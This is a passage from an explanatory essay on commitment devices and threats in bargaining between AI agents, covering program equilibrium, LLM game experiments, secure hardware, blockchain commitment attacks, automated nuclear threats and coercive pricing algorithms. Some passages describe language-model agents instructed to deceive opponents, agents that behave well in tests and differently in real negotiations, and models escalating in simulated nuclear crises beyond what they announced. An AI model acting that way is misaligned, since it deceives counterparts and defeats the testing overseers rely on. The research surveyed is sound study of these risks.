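A strong country 2 would like to prove its strength, because both sides would prefer any division that gave it between 60 and 80 to war. But inspectors would also discover where its defenses are weakest. Country 1 could then launch a sneak attack that would gain it 10 and make country 2 lose 30. Without that information it would not attack, because it would lose more than 10 by hitting the wrong place. Even if country 1 offered 80, the most it would give up to avoid war, country 2 would have only 50 after the attack. That is less than the 60 it expects from war, so it does better to keep the inspectors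 out and fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional as well. Country 2 submits a program that reveals its secrets only if country 1's program will make an acceptable offer and not attack. Suppose that under the two programs, country 2 gets 20 if it is weak and 70 if it is strong. A strong country 2 gets 10 more than it would from war, and country 1's average rises from 74 to 75. A weak country 2 can't pretend to be strong, because the model lets players withhold information but not fake it.

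DiGiovanni and Clifton prove another folk theorem for these commitments. Any feasible payoffs can result from an equilibrium as long as every player, whatever its secret, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome that meets this condition, where an outcome is efficient if no player could do better without another doing worse. In an earlier version of the theorem by Françoise Forges, players could not prove their secrets, so an agreement also had to give nobody a reason to lie. In some bargaining problems, every efficient agreement gives some player a reason to lie.

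Disclosing information to everyone would work less well, because a player who broke the agreement could use that information to resist punishment. The programs therefore have to withhold it from the players they may need to punish.

Like the others, this theorem does not determine the split. A strong country 2 could get anything from 60 to 80, and two programs written for different figures might still go to war. The theorem also requires programs that can verify each other's secrets and future behavior, which DiGiovanni and Clifton said the systems of 2023 could not do.

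Being able to read another agent can hurt even the reader. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2023 that in some games, letting one player simulate the other leaves both worse off. Suppose a firm can join a venture that would earn it and its partner 10 each. If the firm joins, it has to hide a valuable key in one of two places, and the partner can try to steal it. Finding the key would gain the partner 10 and cost the firm 30, while looking in the wrong place would cost the partner 20. A partner that has to guess would lose 5 on average, so it doesn't try, and the venture goes ahead.

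If the partner can simulate the firm's program, it knows where the key will be and will steal it. The firm foresees this and stays out, so both lose the 10 they would have earned. Transparency does harm in this example because it is one-sided. A promise not to steal would save the venture if the firm could also read the partner's code and see that the promise was binding.

### Experiments with readable strategies

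Language models can now read and write the kind of code that program games require. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested reading by asking models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten straight rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and replaced telling names, such as the strategy's title. It still scored 84% when they scrambled every name in the code, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by name. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

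At 88% accuracy, the model still makes about one mistake in every eight predictions, even though nobody designed the programs to fool it. FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on never making such a mistake. Newer models probably read code better, but even an accurate prediction is weaker than a proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing the next one, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other while playing. Some agents had instructions to maximize their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception wherever it helped.

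The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Every type of agent did best against the cooperative agents, but the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation and often responded with countermeasures. Of the programs written after the first stage, 90% showed some reaction to the opponent's previous program.

The researchers simulated a population in which types with above-average payoffs became more common, to see which types might last. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents. In the second game, agents moved around a grid to collect coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's color earned a point but took two from the opponent. Purely self-interested agents drove out both other types in this game.

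This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it might seem, because the programs read each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the agents relied mainly on earlier play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate this way without reading any code. The experiment shows that language models can play program games, but it doesn't show that reading code made them cooperate.

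Glass removed both the repetition and the code. It tested nine strategies, each a short document in ordinary English, in a game where one player, the dictator, either shares an endowment of 60 equally or takes it all. The dictator's strategy could depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Every strategy played both roles against every other and against itself.

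The top strategy was "Mirror", which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. For each of six of the nine strategies, including always sharing and always taking, there was another strategy that did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The ranking did not depend much on which model was the judge. Two other models agreed with Claude on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

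Two Mirrors, like two FairBots, could consistently both share or both take. Logic determines which outcome two FairBots reach, but nothing in the Mirrors' documents determines theirs. The judge chose sharing because it took that to be the spirit of the strategy. Cooperation between agents whose commitments are in plain English may therefore depend on who interprets those commitments.

The clash between second and third place is more worrying. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who takes unfairly, and also from anyone who is generous to such players, on the grounds that generosity helps them keep taking. "Chivalry" treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both share with ordinary cooperators and punish players who always take. But Cooperation coalition also punishes players who always share, and Chivalry punishes it for doing so, so the two take from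 each other. Each scores 4.1 instead of the 6.9 it would get if both shared.

This resembles Kokotajlo's war over fairness, but with milder punishments. Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. When selection was strong, about 80% of starting populations ended up without Chivalry and 20% almost without the coalition. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes, so it mattered very little which strategy won, but every encounter between them harmed both. Glass expects that punishments proportional to the offense would reduce these losses by more than a factor of ten.

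The game was very favorable to cooperation. Glass assumed that money matters less the more of it a player has, so half the endowment was worth about five times as much to the recipient as to the dictator giving it up. The dictator could only split the endowment evenly or give nothing, which left no other split to bargain over. The results suggest that readable strategies can establish trust without any history between the players, but give little evidence of how such strategies would divide a surplus.

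### How much the programs need to see

Most of these models let each program see everything about the other. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when it sees only part. They used eight programs, including FairBot's length-limited version, in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. It cooperated only if it was likely enough to be facing a program it would have cooperated with had it seen the code. A cautious program might require a probability of 80%.

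The researchers then varied transparency from 0, where a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces. When the programs required a probability of 80%, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Cooperation began at 0.14 when the programs required only 50%, but needed full transparency when they required certainty.

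These figures are for signals based on how similarly two programs behave. When signals were based on the similarity of the programs' code, a required probability of 50% was enough for cooperation at 0.07. The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproved assumption about whether one program can always find a short enough proof that another program's search will fail. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

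A sudden threshold is awkward for designers because small increases in transparency might have no effect for a long time until cooperation appears, and a small loss could end it just as abruptly. Partial transparency also removes FairBot's guarantee that it won't cooperate with a defector. A program may cooperate because its opponent will probably do the same, and the opponent may still defect.

Some information about the other side's program does not help players cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, stable pairs of programs that don't randomize can produce only the stable outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent on sample cases has this weakness if the agent can tell a test from a real negotiation, because its owner can then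 make it behave well in tests and differently in real negotiations.

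## Can AI agents bind themselves in a way others can check?

FairBot can rely on another program because it reads the code that will run, and Schelling's bet works only on a seller who has seen it. The other side can rarely inspect an AI agent's commitments this directly. A company's AI purchasing agent may tell a supplier that it cannot pay more than $16,000, but the supplier sees only the message, not the instructions behind it. Economists studied this problem with human delegates long before AI agents existed.

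### Secret instructions to a delegate

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a small ultimatum game. The proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses these amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts the low offer, so the proposer makes it.

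Now suppose the responder can hire a delegate. Under a tough contract, the delegate earns its fee only by refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Under a weak contract, it earns the fee by accepting either offer. If the proposer can read the contract, the responder chooses the tough one and gets the high offer.

If the contract is secret, the responder will say it is tough whatever it contains. A low offer gets the proposer $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer always gets $1. The proposer therefore makes the low offer whenever it thinks the contract has more than a one in five chance of being weak.

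Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts generally cannot work as commitments if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing a delegate, and if the principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. The opponent cannot react to a contract it never sees, so the principal does best to order whatever it would have done itself. Under these conditions, secret delegation leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged.

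Katz added that these conditions usually don't hold in practice, and that a clause written for another purpose may then bind the delegate as a side effect. For example, a company might cap its purchasing agent's spending to prevent fraud. A supplier has more reason to believe in that cap than in one whose only purpose is to get a lower price.

Koçkesen and Ok point out that an opponent who can't see the contract may still see that someone has hired a delegate. A responder willing to accept a low offer could have done so without paying anyone, so the proposer may infer that the contract is tough. This inference is much weaker for AI agents, because they are cheap and people use them to save time.

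Contracts are far more powerful when everyone can see them. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that such contracts can make any efficient outcome of a game the only equilibrium, if we exclude equilibria that rely on empty threats.

### When the view is slightly blurred

Suppose the other side can see the commitment, but not perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. With descriptive names for the moves, they are as follows (the leader's payoff comes first):

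| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader expands | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader holds | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower prefers to yield if the leader expands and to compete if the leader holds. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader gets 5 by expanding and 4 by holding, so it expands.

Now suppose the follower's information is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will expand, it dismisses any report of holding as an error and yields anyway. But then the leader would do better to hold and collect 6. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, the leader holds and the follower competes, so each gets 4 and the leader loses its advantage.

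Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends on ignoring random choices. The same game has another equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower always yields when it sees expansion, and yields about half the time when it sees holding. The leader averages 4.99, almost as much as if the follower could see its choice perfectly. Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower's information is right at least 75% of the time. At 75%, the leader still gets 4.5.

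Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a similar game on students, who played five rounds against different opponents. When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the last. When it was wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Experience strengthened the first-mover advantage, so small errors are probably not a serious obstacle to commitment.

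The cost of observing a commitment may matter more. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader's move makes the payoffs the same as if the move were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep to the commitment. Commitment regains its value if the model allows for players who are not fully rational. Auditing an AI agent can cost much more than reading a price, so a party that wants leverage should make its commitment cost very little to verify.

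### What each device can prove

The main devices for binding an AI agent differ in who can undo them and in what they show to outsiders:

| Device | Who can undo it | What the other side can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a prompt | The agent's owner, in seconds | Only the agent's messages | The owner changes them or the agent ignores them |
| Trained disposition | Anyone able to retrain or replace the model | Past behavior and test results | The model acts differently in a new situation |
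| Published code or weights | The owner, by running something else | What the published version does | A different version does the bargaining |
| Blockchain contract | Usually nobody alone, but the network's participants can together | The exact code and the money it holds | The code has a bug, or the threat concerns something outside the blockchain |
| Secure hardware | The owner, by switching it off | Which program is running | Someone breaks the chip's protection, or nobody can predict the program |
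| Legal contract | The parties by agreement, or a court | The text | Enforcement is slow, costly or uncertain |

A prompt is like a secret contract, because the agent's owner can show it to the other side but can't easily prove that the agent is using it or that no further instructions will follow.

Training is somewhat harder to undo than a prompt. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't retrain it, so stubbornness that the developer trained into the model may be more believable than stubbornness the company wrote into its prompt. But the company can switch models, and a trained disposition doesn't guarantee how the model will act. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o sometimes recognized that one action was best whatever the others did, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable".

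Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, lets an opponent run thousands of practice negotiations against it. But the owner can still add a secret prompt or use another model in the real negotiation.

Secure hardware can close this gap. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering the program inside. The chip can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) reports that this protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for language models.

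Researchers have found ways to extract secrets from these environments, for instance by timing the processor's use of memory. An attacker who obtained the key that signs the attestations could forge them. Even a genuine attestation identifies a model without showing what the model will do.

The owner can also switch the machine off, so secure hardware is better at guaranteeing that a program won't do something than that it will. A program can't reveal a secret while the power is off, but it can't punish a refusal either. To make the punishment certain, the owner has to put it outside the machine, such as in a contract that destroys a deposit unless the program sends a cancellation in time.

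Secure hardware also lets AI agents commit to forgetting what they have seen, which people cannot do. In Schlegel and Sun's example, a spy wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay without checking the list, but has no need to pay after reading it. A program in secure hardware could inspect the list for the buyer and provably delete it if the buyer declined. The same method might help the strong country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example prove its strength without revealing where its defenses are weakest.

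Forgetting can weaken threats too. Bargainers sometimes hold out for a long time to build a reputation for toughness, but Schlegel and Sun note that an agent that provably forgets past offers can't sustain threats based on reputation.

Legal contracts bind the agent's owner, not the agent. They are often incomplete, and enforcing them is expensive. To enforce a confidentiality agreement, for example, a company has to detect a breach and then sue after the damage is done. Courts will generally not enforce an agreement to carry out an illegal threat, so contracts work better for promises than for extortion.

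### Committing first on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain. On some blockchains, anyone can deploy a self-executing contract, which everyone can then read and its creator no longer controls.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a smart contract as a player's decision to remove some of its own later moves. Contracts can depend on one another. In this model, deploying first is never a disadvantage, because the first player can choose a contract that commits it to nothing.

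*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the advantage of commitment with a simple game. Player B has a coin worth 1 to whoever holds it and decides whether to give it to player A. A then decides whether to set off a nuclear weapon that would destroy them both. Without contracts, A's threat to use the weapon is not credible, so B keeps the coin. If A first deploys a contract that sets off the weapon unless A receives the coin, B hands it over.

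The result changes if B can deploy a contract first. B can then use one that keeps the coin under all circumstances, so A gains nothing by threatening. The blockchain's rules for ordering transactions decide which contract comes first, and the order may be partly random. The outcome may therefore depend more on chance than on either player's skill.

A player can also use a contract that reads other contracts to punish another player for defending itself. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023), Landis and Schwartzbach discuss the sealed letters in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. If enemies know that the letter orders retaliation, it may deter them. But if an enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike in response to such a letter, writing one would cause the attack it was meant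 to prevent.

An attacker can use a contract that requires the victim to deploy one exact piece of code and carries out the threat if the victim deploys anything else. The contract therefore doesn't have to analyze every program the victim might deploy.

Other attacks leave almost everyone better off at the expense of a third party. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) analyzes an auction of two identical items among three buyers. Suppose the buyers value an item at 6, 8 and 10 respectively, everyone knows these values, and winners pay what they bid. Normally, the two buyers with the highest values bid just over 6 and win.

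The buyer with a value of 10 can do better by deploying the first contract. It promises to bid almost nothing if both rivals commit to bidding even less, and to bid just over 6 otherwise. If they agree, the first buyer wins one item and the other two have equal chances of getting the second:

| | Normal auction | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the buyer who values an item at 6 | 0 | 3 |
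| Gain to the buyer who values an item at 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Gain to the buyer who values an item at 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Seller's revenue | 12 | 0 |

Both rivals prefer the lottery, so they accept. The attack depends on their values being fairly close. If the lowest value were 3 instead of 6, the middle buyer could gain 5 in a normal auction and would refuse a lottery worth only 4. In larger auctions, the first buyer can win over such rivals by promising them free items. If the buyers' values are spread evenly, the attack almost always works in large auctions where buyers outnumber items by less than 53%.

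Blockchains use similar auctions to decide which transactions to process first, so they are vulnerable in theory. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) also describes the earlier attacks in this literature as theoretical. Ransomware is a related but cruder attack that already exists. The attacker encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, but the victim has to trust the attacker to do so.

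Designers can prevent some of these attacks. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two contracts that hold a buyer's money until a purchase arrives. Under one, the seller can force the buyer to dispute an item that did arrive and so lose a deposit, although the seller gains nothing. The other uses an outside arbiter, which removes the threat. An algorithm can quickly check whether a game resists such attacks if it has two players who see all the moves, but checking larger games is intractable in general.

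A blockchain's participants can also override a contract by changing the blockchain's code. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by a contract on Ethereum, and took about $60 million. Ethereum's participants changed the blockchain's code to undo the theft, and those who disagreed kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. They would be unlikely to do the same for two bargaining agents whose ordinary contract went wrong.

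A blockchain contract is most reliable when the money at stake is already inside it. If the trigger is an outside event, such as a late delivery, someone has to report it to the contract, which will act on the report even if it is wrong.

### What language models do with binding contracts

Recent experiments have given language models working commitment devices. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

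In some versions, the models could sign a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. For example, a player who defected against a cooperator might have to give the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating would earn 2 whatever the other player did. In other versions, the models could let a mediator choose for them. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegated to it, and defect for a player who delegated alone.

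The models wrote the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The researchers compared these devices with repeated play and with reputation, which let players see how a new partner had treated others. The figures below show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average:

| Setting | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One-off game with no device | 7% |
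| Reputation | 23% to 32%, depending on how much history players saw |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In a simulated population where the more successful models spread, contracts, mediators and repeated play each achieved about 99% or more. The models had instructions to maximize their own points, so they were not cooperating out of kindness.

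The contracts did not divide the gains evenly, so a binding contract can secure cooperation and still leave a weak bargainer with a poor deal. On average, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning got 114% of the gain that full cooperation would bring over mutual defection, while Claude got only 56%, though with a wide margin of error. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

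In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of colored squares, spending a chip of the matching color on each step. Each player began with chips of mostly one color, so it often needed its partner to spend chips on some of its moves. Without contracts, players could promise to spend chips for their partner later, but nothing enforced those promises.

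Across six models, players failed to keep 32% of these promises when due, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. A plain promise from an AI agent may therefore be very reliable or almost worthless, depending on the model.

The researchers then let players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, software turned the agreed terms into code and enforced them automatically. In another, the contract stayed in English, and a separate language model judged at each step whether it applied. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the code contract and 46% with the English one.

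The English contracts covered about as many squares as the code contracts, but players with English contracts made fewer of the additional trades they needed, often because they thought the contract already covered them. In this experiment, an exact record of what the contract did not cover seems to have been as useful as the enforcement.

On boards where only one player needed help, the code contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In a third version, players could agree to transfer points at the end of the game. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it demands negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. These players could reach the goal alone, so their demands were believable without any commitment device.

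These results are much better evidence about agreements than about threats. In both experiments, a contract took effect only if the players accepted it, and a model that disliked the terms could refuse and play the ordinary game. A threat takes effect without the target's consent and makes refusal worse than it would be without the threat. The researchers also enforced the contracts, so no model had to work out whether its opponent was bound.

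Whether a commitment needs the other player's consent can change the outcome even when nobody makes a threat. Zhu and colleagues proved that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma when players can adopt a joint plan that binds them only if both accept it. By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players will not achieve cooperation in that game when each can commit to payments without the other's agreement.

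The experiments show that current models can write binding terms, understand how those terms change the game and act accordingly. A model needs the same skills to make an automated threat or to recognize one. To find out how much leverage such a threat gives, researchers would have to let one agent bind itself to a punishment without the other's agreement, and vary how much of that commitment the other agent can see.

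## Do automated threats make the other side give in?

An automated threat can fail because the target doubts that the machine will carry it out, or because the target believes it and refuses anyway. The target in the earlier example would lose 10 by complying and 50 if punished, so it should comply once it puts the chance of punishment above 20%. If automation raises its estimate from 5% to 15%, it thinks punishment is three times as likely but still refuses. If its estimate was already 40%, it would have complied without automation. Automation changes the outcome only when it raises the estimate from below 20% to above it, so evidence that people believe automated threats more does not by itself show that they give in.

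### Nuclear threats backed by a machine

The Soviet Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, automated the transfer of launch authority but left a person to launch the missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain in *Out of the Loop* that, once switched on, the system monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If it didn't, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

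Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether a state could use a fully automatic nuclear system to seize territory, rather than only to retaliate. The system would have to make a threat believable even though carrying it out would be suicidal. Leaders can also make nuclear threats more believable by vowing publicly to act or putting their forces on high alert, but someone must still choose to fire. An automated system can fire without that choice, although people have to build it, turn it on and decide whether to include an override.

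Schwartz and Horowitz ran three surveys in the United Kingdom about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In the human-controlled version of this threat, Putin had given the order to the military in the usual way. In the automated version, an AI system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

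The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the general public, about half of whom read each version. Automation raised their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat by about 12 percentage points. It also made them less willing to defy Russia. Among those who read the automated version, 20% strongly opposed using missiles or aircraft, compared with 11% of the others. Greater belief in the threat explained only a little over a quarter of this drop in willingness.

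The wording may have helped, because the automated version said outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second survey of about 1,060 people. Respondents still believed the automated threat more, but the difference in their willingness to defy the two threats was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, 117 members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. Their average answers were as follows:

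| | Warning that does not mention nuclear weapons | Nuclear threat, human-controlled | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if defied | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The MPs found the automated threat no more believable than the human-controlled one, but about 9 percentage points fewer were willing to defy it. In the second survey, the public found the automated threat more believable but did not clearly concede more. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect on answers on the seven-point scale than automating it did.

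Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why the MPs might concede more to automated threats without believing the threats more. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis, and so wanted to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down to a machine. The second reason would apply to an AI agent only if it had to justify its concessions to someone.

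In the first survey, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO complied, by over 13 points, about as much as it raised the estimated chance of punishment for defiance. A target gains from complying only to the extent that compliance makes it safer. Suppose punishment means a loss of 50 and complying means a loss of 10. If defiance is punished 60% of the time, and a faulty machine punishes compliance 45% of the time, complying reduces the expected loss from punishment by only 7.5, so the target should refuse. By this reasoning, automation gave the public little or no extra reason to comply, and their greater caution seems to reflect alarm more than calculation. Automation did not significantly change the MPs' estimates of the risk of accidents.

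Schwartz and Horowitz worry largely about that risk. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. An automatic launcher might have nobody to make that judgment. Hackers could also use it to start a war between their enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to reject such a system, but think a leader losing a conventional war might risk using one.

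The surveys also assured respondents that the machine existed and was on, and a real target would lack that confirmation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an article about the results, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state is unlikely to show its launch software to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. If claiming to have an automated system brings leverage, states without one also have a reason to make the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think partial belief could be enough to make a target consider backing down, but they call the effects modest, and many respondents did not change their minds.

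### Threats between language models

The surveys measured what people said they would support, whereas Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models make threats and respond to them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since overtaken by newer models, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once.

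On every turn, both models simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model also published a signal of what it was about to do and a statement of what it would do if provoked, but it could then act differently. The opponent saw the signal only on the following turn, next to what the model had actually done.

Payne counted 285 conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them (27%). Opponents de-escalated even less often after nuclear attacks, in 14% or 18% of cases (the paper gives both figures). The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even a symbolic one.

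Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Opponents backed down after 27% of threats, but the other 73% include cases where the opponent carried on as before. Judging whether threats backfired also requires knowing how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made only 34 and followed through more reliably, but its opponents backed down at almost the same rate, 29%.

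The game's rules gave the models little reason to comply. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, whoever held more territory on the fifteenth turn took everything. Schelling's tactic works only if the target does better by conceding than by refusing, and a model that was about to lose could save nothing by conceding. The scoring also rewarded some threats directly. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening to destroy the other's cities could gain territory whether or not the other model took the threat seriously.

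The models were not bound by their signals, so the simulation tests reputation rather than commitment. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced in 60% to 70% of its more aggressive moves. GPT-5.2 earned a reputation for restraint. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it had so often done less than it signaled that Gemini dismissed its latest warnings as a bluff, just before GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes. An agent can always depart from its reputation like this, but a binding commitment that its opponent could read would prevent such a surprise.

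Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped conflict up. This rests on the three games in which a model played itself:

| Model | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the claim. But the two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while the pair with low credibility took a nuclear step first. One game per model is too few to separate the effect of credibility from other differences between the models. The games do suggest that it matters whether an agent is believed to be willing to attack or expected to show restraint.

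Payne's paper reports the widely quoted figure of 95%, or 20 of 21 games, for two different things. The first is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The second is the share that reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above. Two of the higher levels are only threats, so a game could count towards the second figure without anyone firing a weapon.

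Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, criticize how commentators have used such results. They consider it a category error to treat games between language models as wargames, because wargames are meant to study human judgment and these games produce data only about the models. They also find the escalation unsurprising, because language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

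The first criticism matters little when the question is how AI agents bargain with each other, since answering that question requires data about the models. The second matters more. If models refuse to concede because of what they have read, developers could change this through training, and agents from different developers might respond differently to the same threat.

A model may respond differently when asked the same question again. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each question to eight models five times, with the answer options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. With this much variation, 21 games are too few to establish how often threats work.

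Non-binding messages can also make conflict less likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to attack. Each did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by being attacked while peaceful. Without communication, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when the agents could send each other public messages. But nearly all the attacks in both versions came in the first round, before either agent could have read a message. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the agents knowing that they would be able to talk, rather than from anything they said.

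### A seller that punishes price cuts

Online shops already use automated responses to put pressure on rivals, though with much lower stakes. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) found from hourly data that five major online retailers each changed prices at their own regular interval, ranging from once a week to several times an hour, apparently with automated rules.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show how a fast seller could use such a rule to make a slower one raise its prices. In their numerical example, two sellers offer similar products that cost nothing to produce. Each sells a quantity of 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other's price. Under ordinary competition, both charge $1.00 and earn $0.75.

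Suppose seller A installs software that reacts instantly to seller B's price, while B can change its price only at fixed intervals. A commits to charging $1.93 as long as B charges $2.15. If B charges anything else, the software switches to the most profitable price for A given B's new price.

1. If B charges $2.15, it sells few units at a high price and earns 0.76.
2. If B undercuts A, its best price is $1.14. A's software drops to $1.05 at once, and B again earns 0.76. B therefore gains nothing by undercutting, and the slightest inducement is enough to make it charge $2.15.
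3. If A could not react, B could cut its price to $1.31 while A was stuck at $1.93, and earn about 1.29. A's speed removes this temptation.

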